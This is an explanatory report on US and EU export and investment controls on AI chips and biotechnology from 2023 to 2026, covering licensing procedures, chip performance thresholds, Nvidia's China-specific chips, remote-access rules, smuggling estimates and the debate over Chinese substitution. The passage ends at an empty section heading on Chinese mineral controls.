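# US and EU export and investment controls on advanced AI and biotechnology, 2023 to 2024

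## How export and investment controls work, and how AI and biotechnology came under them

Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. Investment controls govern what foreigners may buy in a country, or what the country's own investors may fund abroad. In 2023 and 2024 the United States and the European Union extended these controls from advanced computer chips towards artificial intelligence and, more hesitantly, biotechnology. Both technologies are dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military applications, or beneficial and harmful ones. For example, an AI model that designs proteins for medicines might also help someone design a toxin.

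One common reading of 2023 and 2024 is that regulators mostly gathered information about biotechnology, and wrote binding rules where AI could make it easier to misuse biology. Whether that is right depends on who has to do what under each instrument, above which threshold, and under which law. Nearly all of the instruments reuse legal mechanisms that are much older than the AI models they now cover.

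### Licences, lists and end uses

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls on dual-use items. According to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), a report by Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service, BIS has nine days after receiving a licence application to decide it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments, usually State, Defense and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and a department that does not respond is treated as having no objection. Disputes go up through three interagency committees and can reach the President. The committees must finish within 90 days of the application, although requests for information can pause the count.

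Very little trade goes through this procedure. In 2019 items on the control list made up 13.7% of US exports by value, but only 0.4% of exports, worth $6.3 billion, needed a licence. BIS reviewed 32,993 applications for tangible goods that year. It approved about 85%, denied just over 1% and returned the rest because they were incomplete or the sale needed no licence. The Congressional Research Service points out that exporters who expect a refusal tend not to apply, so the low denial rate does not show that the controls block few sales.

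The Commerce Control List sets out which items are controlled. Each entry has a control number (ECCN), a technical description and a reason for control. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on that reason and the destination. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components; a D in that place would mean software and an E technology. Most entries implement commitments the United States made in four international groups. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement founded in 1985, is the one that covers biology. Its 43 members agree on common lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment that could be used in a weapons programme. Parts of biotechnology were therefore under export control decades before anyone proposed controlling an AI model.

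Sharing knowledge can also require a licence. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, US law deems this an export to the engineer's home country. The controls don't cover fundamental research, which is a large exemption in fields where scientists publish much of what they find.

An end-use rule, which officials call a "catch-all" control, depends on the purpose of a sale and can apply to goods that are on no control list. An exporter can sell an ordinary laboratory instrument to most buyers without a licence, but needs one if it knows the instrument will go to a biological weapons programme. The administration of George H. W. Bush built up these controls against chemical, biological and missile programmes at the end of the Cold War, when concern had shifted from one rival bloc to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

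### Restricted companies and foreign-made goods

Some restrictions depend on who the buyer is. BIS first published its Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that diverted goods to weapons programmes. It later widened the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and in 2019 it added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Suppliers to most listed companies need a licence for every item under US jurisdiction, and BIS reviews their applications with a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses them unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to.

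A restricted company can sometimes buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. On 29 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this route by extending the restrictions to foreign firms at least 50% owned by listed parties. Six weeks later, it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade deal with China, the law firm Skadden reported in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

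US export controls can apply to a chip that a Taiwanese firm makes in Taiwan, for example because it contains American parts. Under the de minimis rule, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA summarises in *De minimis Regulation*, a foreign product may need a US licence if controlled American parts exceed a set percentage of its value.

The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can cover foreign products that contain nothing American. It applies to products that were made directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment is itself a product of that technology. Leading chip factories depend on American design software and machines, so in principle the rule covers most advanced chips in the world.

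Before 2020, as the law review article *Out of Control* recounts, the rule applied only to products that the government considered dangerous in themselves and that were bound for particular destinations. The first Trump administration then wrote a version for named companies, with Huawei as the main target, that applied whether or not the product itself was considered dangerous. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, this version covers an item if it comes from the specified US technology or equipment and the seller knows that a company marked on the Entity List is a party to the deal or will build the item into its own products. Even a maker of unfinished wafers needs a licence to ship them to another manufacturer if it knows that the finished chip is for a marked company. In February 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gathered the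 scattered versions of the rule into one section of its regulations, and it put them to a new use eight months later.

### Money coming in and money going out

Inward investment screening is government review of foreign purchases of, or stakes in, domestic companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments chaired by the Treasury, conducts the US reviews. Many filings are voluntary, but a 2018 reform made some compulsory, including those for certain deals in critical technology. The parties can file a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review that may lead to an investigation. CFIUS can clear a deal, attach conditions to it, or ask the President to block it if no conditions would remove the national security risk.

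The law firm Paul, Weiss reviewed CFIUS's recent practice in its *2024 Year in Review* (2024). In 2023, 54% of notices went on to the second stage, a little over a fifth of deals needed conditions, and the parties abandoned nine deals after CFIUS found that no conditions would resolve its concerns. In May 2024 President Biden ordered a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency company to sell land within a mile of a missile base in Wyoming. In November 2024 the Treasury raised the maximum fine from $250,000 to $5 million per violation, or in some cases the value of the deal.

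Outbound investment controls restrict what a country's own investors may fund abroad. Neither of the older systems covers this. If an American fund buys a share of an AI company in Shanghai, it needs no export licence because it ships nothing, and inbound screening does not apply because no foreigner has bought anything in the United States. The fund may still bring the company advice and contacts as well as money. The United States had no general control of this kind until the Treasury's rule of October 2024, which took effect on 2 January 2025 and applies to China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

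Investment controls restrict investors to different degrees. The Treasury's rule prohibits some transactions and requires investors to report others. A third technique, prior authorisation, requires the investor to wait for the government's approval before completing the deal. Compulsory CFIUS filings and ordinary export licences come close to this. A reporting duty leaves the decision about the deal with the investor, but it is still legally binding. A binding rule can therefore also be a way to gather information, which complicates the common reading of the period that treats the two as opposites.

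### The legal bases

The American measures rest on four legal authorities. Export controls are authorized by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its predecessor lapsed so often that presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force for most of the period from 1994 to 2018. The 2018 act has no expiry date. It also lets BIS issue a final rule without first seeking public comment, which helps explain how BIS can impose or suspend a control within days.

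The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the President, once he has declared a national emergency, to regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. President Biden relied on it for his August 2023 order on investment in China (Washington International Trade Association, *U.S. Export Controls Against China*, 2024).

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, supplies the other two powers. Section 721 is the basis for CFIUS. A separate part lets the government demand information from industry for the national defence, and the Biden administration used it in October 2023 to require reports from developers of the largest AI models. None of these laws mentions training runs or protein design, so officials had to apply powers that Congress had written for other purposes.

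The EU treaties give the Union authority over trade with the rest of the world but leave national security solely to each member state, and security controls on trade involve both. As a compromise, the EU has a common list of dual-use items, and national authorities decide on the licences. The screening of foreign buyers works in a similar way. The European Commission may give an opinion on a purchase, but the member state concerned decides. The Netherlands made a national decision to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chip-making machines to China. The Commission has sought its own powers over exports of key technologies such as semiconductors, but all 27 member states would have to agree, and *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, predicts slow progress. This is one reason why the EU's economic security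 strategy of June 2023 led first to assessments and recommendations.

### Training compute and biological design tools

A rule about AI models needs some way to tell a powerful model from a weak one, preferably before the model exists. Regulators in both jurisdictions chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A widely used estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

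The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A token is a unit of training data, such as a short piece of a word or, in a biological model, one building block of a protein. For every token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

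OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. A smaller model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly twenty times as many. The thresholds that governments wrote in 2023 and 2024 lie between 10^23 and 10^26. They are easy to apply but rather crude, because the formula does not account for the quality of the data or the training method, and two models trained with the same compute can differ widely in ability. The formula also needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters on each token.

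A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as the sequences of known proteins, to predict or design molecules. A researcher can use one to design proteins with a desired property, such as binding to a certain virus, and then make and test the candidates in a laboratory. These tools have usually needed far less compute than the largest language models, so some rules set a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological sequence data (the order of units in DNA, RNA or proteins).

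### From "emerging technologies" to the chip rule

The act of 2018 gave the old system a permanent legal basis. It also required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to require licences to export them, at least to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Edward Royce, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, named artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors as the gaps the law would close.

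On 19 November 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began looking for emerging technologies to control by publishing its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, a request for comments on fourteen broad categories. The first category listed was biotechnology, with four examples, including synthetic biology and genetic engineering. The second was AI, with eleven examples, including neural networks, speech recognition and AI chips. The notice imposed no controls. BIS asked how to define emerging technologies and how controls would affect American leadership. By law, it also had to consider whether foreigners were developing the same technologies and whether US controls would slow their spread.

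A BIS listing would subject a technology to export controls and also give CFIUS oversight of foreign investment in it, which mattered to young biotechnology firms because they depend on investment. According to *BIO, NVCA urge U.S. to ensure export controls won't hinder innovation*, in the trade publication BioCentury, the biotechnology industry association BIO asked the Commerce Department to consider the full effect on US leadership before controlling any specific biotechnology. The National Venture Capital Association warned that too broad a definition could harm domestic innovation. After requests from the public, BIS extended its comment period by three weeks, to 10 January 2019.

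The objections seem to have worked. The Congressional Research Service found that by June 2021 BIS had listed specific items but not the broad categories. The clearest AI example was software that automates the analysis of satellite and other geographic images. In biology, BIS listed a type of single-use chamber for growing cells and microbes. It also proposed controlling software for machines that assemble DNA, and made that rule final in October 2021. Some members of Congress complained that the slow pace left CFIUS without the definitions it needed. At this stage, biotechnology was controlled at least as heavily as AI, because it was already subject to the older lists of pathogens and equipment and received at least as many new entries.

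US policy on AI and biotechnology diverged in the autumn of 2022. On 12 September President Biden signed *Executive Order 14081* (2022), on biotechnology and biomanufacturing. Its opening section warned that foreign adversaries were acquiring American technology and biological data by legal and illegal means. But its provisions on research, data and manufacturing gave tasks only to federal agencies and required nothing new of exporters or investors. Five departments and agencies had to report on the uses of biotechnology, the White House science office had to plan how to protect biological data, and the Department of Homeland Security had to assess weak points in the industry's infrastructure. President Trump revoked the order on 14 March 2025 (Bergeson and Hutton, *President Trump Revokes 2022 EO on Advancing Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing*, 2025).

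Four days after Biden signed it, his national security adviser announced a change of doctrine. The United States had previously tried to stay "a couple of generations" ahead of its rivals, but Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, now wanted as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He named computing (including AI), biotechnology and clean energy as the three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade. He also announced work on outbound investment and pointed to an order issued the day before that gave CFIUS new guidance.

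William Reinsch, a trade specialist at CSIS, objected in *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag* that Sullivan had ignored the cost to technology companies that pay for their research with export revenue, and that the old policy of strict controls on a few items was giving way to something closer to the Cold War. He expected an order on outbound investment to name the same fields as the CFIUS order, which listed AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and several others. The order of August 2023 named semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, but not biotechnology.

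BIS put the new doctrine into practice on 7 October 2022 with a rule on chips for China that combined most of the devices described above. According to Converge Digest's *Summary of new US multilateral controls*, BIS added advanced chips, and computers containing them, to the control list, required licences for items going to Chinese supercomputers or chip production, and extended its reach over certain foreign-made products. Five days later, Sullivan described the approach as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of technologies (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, October 2022). These technologies were to be "chokepoints", and advanced chips fitted that description well because AI developers cannot do without them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) calls semiconductors essential building blocks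 of AI.

Later measures followed the pattern of the chip rule, which defines the technology by a number and the target by a list of countries. BIS revised the rule several times. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* reports that BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI systems need, in December 2024. Sullivan's September speech had ranked biotechnology beside computing, but no comparable rule covered it at the start of 2023.

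### Instruments of 2023 and 2024

| Date | Where | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2023 | EU | The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief publish the European Economic Security Strategy |
| 9 August 2023 | US | President Biden orders controls on investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | A Dutch licence requirement for further advanced chip-making machines takes effect |
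| 3 October 2023 | EU | The Commission recommends risk assessments for semiconductors, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology |
| 17 October 2023 | US | BIS issues a revised and wider chip rule |
| 30 October 2023 | US | President Biden's order on AI requires reports from developers of the largest models and calls for DNA synthesis screening |
| 24 January 2024 | EU | The Commission proposes a new regulation on screening foreign investment and publishes white papers on export controls and outbound investment |
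| 29 January 2024 | US | BIS proposes identity checks on foreign customers of cloud computing companies |
| 28 February 2024 | US | President Biden orders limits on transfers of bulk personal data, including genetic data, to countries of concern |
| April 2024 | US | BIS corrects and clarifies the chip rule |
| 29 April 2024 | US | The White House science office publishes its framework for DNA synthesis screening |
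| 1 August 2024 | EU | The AI Act enters into force |
| 9 September 2024 | US | The House of Representatives passes the BIOSECURE Act, a bill on Chinese biotechnology suppliers |
| 11 September 2024 | US | BIS proposes regular reports from developers of the largest AI models |
| 28 October 2024 | US | The Treasury issues its final rule on outbound investment |
| November 2024 | US | The Treasury raises CFIUS fines and widens the committee's powers to demand information |
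| 2 December 2024 | US | BIS extends the chip controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment |
| 27 December 2024 | US | The Justice Department issues its final rule on bulk personal data, including human genetic data |

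## US export controls on AI chips

The October 2022 chip rule and its revisions rely on figures that chip makers publish in their datasheets. To find out whether a sale to China needs a licence, a seller uses these figures to calculate a score and compares it with the thresholds in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most large AI models, has several times designed a chip for China that falls just outside the thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security has responded by changing the test or by ordering Nvidia to apply for licences anyway. Since 2025 the government has twice allowed sales of chips it had previously blocked.

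### Link speed and processing speed: the test of October 2022

A company that trains a large AI model spreads the work over thousands of chips, which exchange intermediate results throughout. How useful a chip is for training therefore depends on its own speed and on how fast it can pass data to the others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a threshold for each. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

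- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, leaving aside its memory.
- Its processing speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, came to at least 4,800.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip works on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying speed by bit length puts both on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

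Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 4,992, and exchanges 600 gigabytes a second. Its score was 4% above the threshold and its transfer rate was exactly at the threshold, so BIS probably had this chip in mind when it chose them. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor and the same score but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so the A800 needed no licence. Nvidia later made the H800 from its faster H100 in the same way.

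Slower links between chips make training less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate with software that moves less data between them. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its model V3, which it trained on 2,048 H800s in late 2024.

### Processing performance and density: the test of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this route by dropping link speed, or "interconnect bandwidth", from the test, a change that the National Law Review listed first among its updates. BIS also wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into the equal of a restricted one. It therefore defined two quantities:

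total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula, so a seller can usually multiply the datasheet speed by the bit length. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and the area includes all logic dies with modern, three-dimensional transistors.

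A chip falls under the entry if it meets any of the four lines below.

| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The density threshold makes it harder to avoid the controls by splitting a design into smaller chips. If a company split an A100 design into three chips, each with a third of the silicon and a third of the speed, each would have a TPP of 1,664. Their density would still be about 6, so all three would need a licence under a.2. If the company split the design into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248, which is below the minimum of 1,600, and the entry would not cover them.

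Sellers need a licence to export data-centre chips in part a, and BIS refuses licences for China by default. Sellers can export data-centre chips in part b to China under an exception if they notify BIS first. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to review the notification and can refuse use of the exception, so it is a form of prior authorisation, although BIS describes it as a notification. The same procedure covers chips for other uses, such as gaming, if their TPP is 4,800 or more. Chips for those uses with a lower TPP are outside the entry.

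Nvidia's specifications, with die areas of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the H100 and H20, give these results under the two tests:

| Chip | Trillion operations a second at 16 bits | Link speed, gigabytes a second | TPP | Performance density | Licence for China under the 2022 test | Under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | yes | yes |
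| A800 | 312 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | no | yes |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 15,824 | 19.4 | yes | yes |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | no | no |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision. Its density is well above the 1.6 required by line b.1, but its TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the required 2,400. Two trillion more operations a second would have met that threshold. Its TPP is high enough for line b.2, but its density is about 9% too low. The H20 uses the same large die as the H100 with much of the processing capacity switched off, and the unused silicon still counts towards the area used to calculate density. The entry would have covered the H20 if it had delivered the same performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres.

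The H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing speed, but it kept the H100's fast links to other chips and read memory faster, at 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35. Memory speed matters more for running a finished model than for training one, because a chip generating text repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory. The 2023 test measured only processing speed, so it did not restrict memory speed.

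BIS also extended the controls from China to all countries under a US arms embargo and to others it considered likely transit points, such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It would generally approve applications for the likely transit points. Companies headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, faced the restrictions wherever they took delivery. BIS had found Chinese firms buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad, and it asked cloud companies to comment on possible rules about remote use. It did not adopt a general licence requirement for remote use until November 2026.

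BIS gave mainly military reasons for the chip rule, the strictest AI control of the period, and fears about biology played little part in it. BIS mentioned weapons of mass destruction in general terms, but its examples of what the most capable AI models could do for an army included unmanned combat systems, missile guidance and cyberattacks, and nothing biological.

### Memory, tools and listings: December 2024

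A chip factory with the right machines and parts can make up for a ban on finished chips. The 2022 rule restricted American equipment for Chinese factories that made the most advanced processors and memory. On 2 December 2024 BIS added 24 types of chip-making equipment and three types of software to the controls. It also put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, nearly all of them Chinese, including factories, toolmakers and investment firms.

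It also wrote new foreign direct product rules that required a US licence for some machines made abroad, even if they contained only a small component that came from American technology. Machines from Japan and the Netherlands were exempt because both countries had their own controls, but machines from South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt.

The other addition was high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States made it in large volumes. BIS again based the threshold on a ratio, setting it at 2 gigabytes a second of data rate per square millimetre of memory area. All high-bandwidth memory in production at the time was above this threshold, and a stack of the generation in the H100 reaches about 7.

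The control covered memory stacks sold separately, but not those already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could therefore still sell the H20, which contains six stacks, while Huawei could no longer buy the same stacks for its own AI chips. Chinese companies had several months' warning from press reports and stockpiled the memory. BIS also left ChangXin Memory Technologies, the Chinese company closest to making such memory, off the Entity List.

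### The worldwide licensing rule of January 2025

On 15 January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It replaced the list of risky destinations with a licence requirement for sending the most powerful AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination.

Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy chips almost freely. China and other countries under arms embargoes remained under a presumption of denial. Most other countries each received a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP per chip. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for one buyer, about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the quota. Cloud companies could get permission for larger data centres if they kept most of their computing power in the United States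 and allied countries.

The framework was also the first US export control on a general class of AI models. It covered the weights, or trained parameters, of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, roughly 300 times the training compute of GPT-3. Published weights were exempt because anyone could already download them, and the threshold would rise if developers released open models trained with more compute. A company would have needed a licence to store covered weights outside the allied countries. One of BIS's reasons for the control was that such models might help with weapons of mass destruction, so the common reading of the period fits this control better than it fits the chip thresholds.

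Nobody had to comply with the quotas or the control on weights, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the main duties were to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. Officials called the framework too bureaucratic and said it would push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers.

A narrower rule on chip factories remained in force. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC discovered that processors it made for another Chinese client matched Huawei's AI chips. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded on 16 January with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Contract manufacturers must now presume that an advanced processor falls under part a of the chip entry unless the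 designer is on an approved list or has authorisation, or the manufacturer can show by other permitted means that the chip is too weak to be covered.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, and for any other chip with the same memory speed or link speed. BIS imposed the requirement by letter, which it can do for a single company without changing the published thresholds. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. The administration reversed course only three months later, assuring Nvidia that it could resume sales, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August President Trump said that the government would receive 15% of the revenue.

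By then the Chinese government had become the greater obstacle to H20 sales. It summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible security flaws in the chip and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, and sales remained small.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed exports of the H200, which matches the H100's processing speed but has more and faster memory. Its TPP is more than three times the threshold in line a.1 and nearly seven times that of the H20. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It keeps the presumption of denial for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Memory speed, which the 2023 test left out, thus became part of the published rules.

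Under the policy, the Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* adds that China may buy no more than half the number sold in the United States, that the chips may not be used for military purposes, and that the US government takes up to 25% of the revenue.

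Many in Congress objected, including members of the president's own party. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for certain chip exports (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, argued that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely.

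On 19 November 2026 Mast published the licence data. Export licence applications are normally confidential, but the 2018 act lets congressional committees obtain and in some cases release them. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, identifies these as Nvidia and AMD chips approved from December 2025 through May 2026. Of the approved chips, 31% were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military: Tencent (150,000), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000).

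If every approved chip had the TPP of an H200, the approvals would total about 13.9 billion TPP, more than 17 times the three-year quota that the January 2025 framework would have given a country such as India or Brazil.

Three people with knowledge of the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals of Nvidia H200 exports to China, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Some approvals went through over the objections of other agencies, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, which relies on the same report. The Commerce Department replied that the January policy adds significant national security requirements.

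Far fewer chips have arrived than BIS approved, because the Chinese authorities limited imports. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese authorities let ByteDance and Tencent import a first batch in August but required most of each company's allowance, of up to 100,000 chips, to stay outside the mainland. Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters. Nvidia now says it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

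### Remote access and the position in December 2026

A Chinese company can still train a model over the internet on chips that it keeps in Malaysia or rents from a data centre there. Under the older rules, renting computing power was not in itself an export.

BIS changed this in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out three main changes:

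- Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres which provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The earlier licence requirements for riskier destinations return, and BIS adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Sales there to American-owned buyers are exempt, but the exporter must report them.
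- Contract manufacturers have fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip.

All five added countries would have had quotas under the January 2025 framework. After abandoning worldwide licensing, the administration has therefore restored part of it for the countries it considers the main transit routes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Such a statement is unusual for a regulator, and it suggests that the White House had partly taken control of chip policy from BIS. As of December 2026, US policy is looser than in 2024 on the chips that China may buy, but tighter on the computing power that Chinese companies may rent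 abroad.

### Losses, smuggling and Chinese capacity

Export controls reduce American suppliers' sales. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Federal Reserve study, used data on supply relationships to identify American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. It compared the suppliers' share prices around each announcement with the prices predicted from the overall market's movement. The suppliers' shares fell 2.5% on average relative to that prediction, a total loss of about $130 billion in market value. The suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not under controls, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. The study found no sign that they made up for this with new partners at home or in friendly countries.

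These figures cover many industries and mostly earlier controls, so they are only a rough guide to the effects of the chip rule. Nvidia, the largest supplier, has had more demand than it could meet. Its data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $115 billion two years later, while the controls were tightened. The fear that lost Chinese revenue would leave too little money for American research has not come true for Nvidia, though it would have sold more without the controls.

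Smuggling is harder to measure. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on indirect evidence such as press reports and resale offers. Prosecutions give a lower bound. In December 2025 the Justice Department described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Mast's committee also says Nvidia named possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries in its licence applications.

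*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) includes data on 500 large AI computing systems. The United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world total, and Chinese operators have become more secretive, so China's true share could be higher. China's own production of AI chips was also small in 2025. Kessler told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year, and American companies have since applied to sell China 17 times as many in half a year.

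Chinese AI models trail American ones by much less than one might expect from these figures. The research group Epoch AI combined the results of many benchmarks into one index and measured how long Chinese developers took to match each American advance. Since 2023 the delay has averaged about seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. Chips are only one possible cause. American companies also spend more, and Chinese developers can shorten the delay by training on the output of American models.

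### Did the controls slow China or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls can cite Chinese developers such as DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company had never been short of money and that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips. Besides restricting training, a chip shortage limits how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments it can run, and benchmark scores don't measure either effect.

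DeepSeek's V3 came close to the best American models, and the company put the cost of its final training run at only $5.6 million. Critics argue that this shows how little the controls achieved. But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to sell to China until the October 2023 revision. The model is good evidence that the 2022 test was badly designed, but much weaker evidence about the 2023 test, whose effects would take longer to appear because Chinese companies already had large stocks of chips.

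The argument that controls would speed up substitution predates the evidence for it. One of the 43 comments that BIS received on the 2022 rule came from a member of Congress, who passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. Nvidia has argued ever since that Chinese developers who cannot buy its chips will write their software for Huawei's, and that China will eventually export a complete rival system. James's account of 2026 fits this prediction, with domestic chips taking over the Chinese market just as the H200 became available.

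China was trying to develop its own chips years before the first US chip controls. Its government set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a target in 2015. The controls gave private Chinese companies, which had generally preferred Nvidia chips before 2022, a new reason to cooperate with that effort. They also made self-sufficiency harder to achieve by restricting the chipmaking machines and memory that Huawei needs.

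According to the 2026 licence data, sellers applied to ship 3.4 million chips. They would hardly have done so without serious interest from Chinese buyers, so domestic chips evidently do not yet meet demand in quantity or quality. Yet few of the approved chips arrived, because Beijing restricted imports to protect its own industry. When a government is willing to do that, relaxing American controls does little to slow the switch to domestic chips. The controls probably sped up that switch, but relaxing them in 2026 has not reversed it, and gives the Chinese companies allowed to import the chips more computing power in the meantime. On present evidence, the critics are more accurate about what happened after 2022, but the supporters have the better argument about what to do now.

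### Chinese controls on minerals

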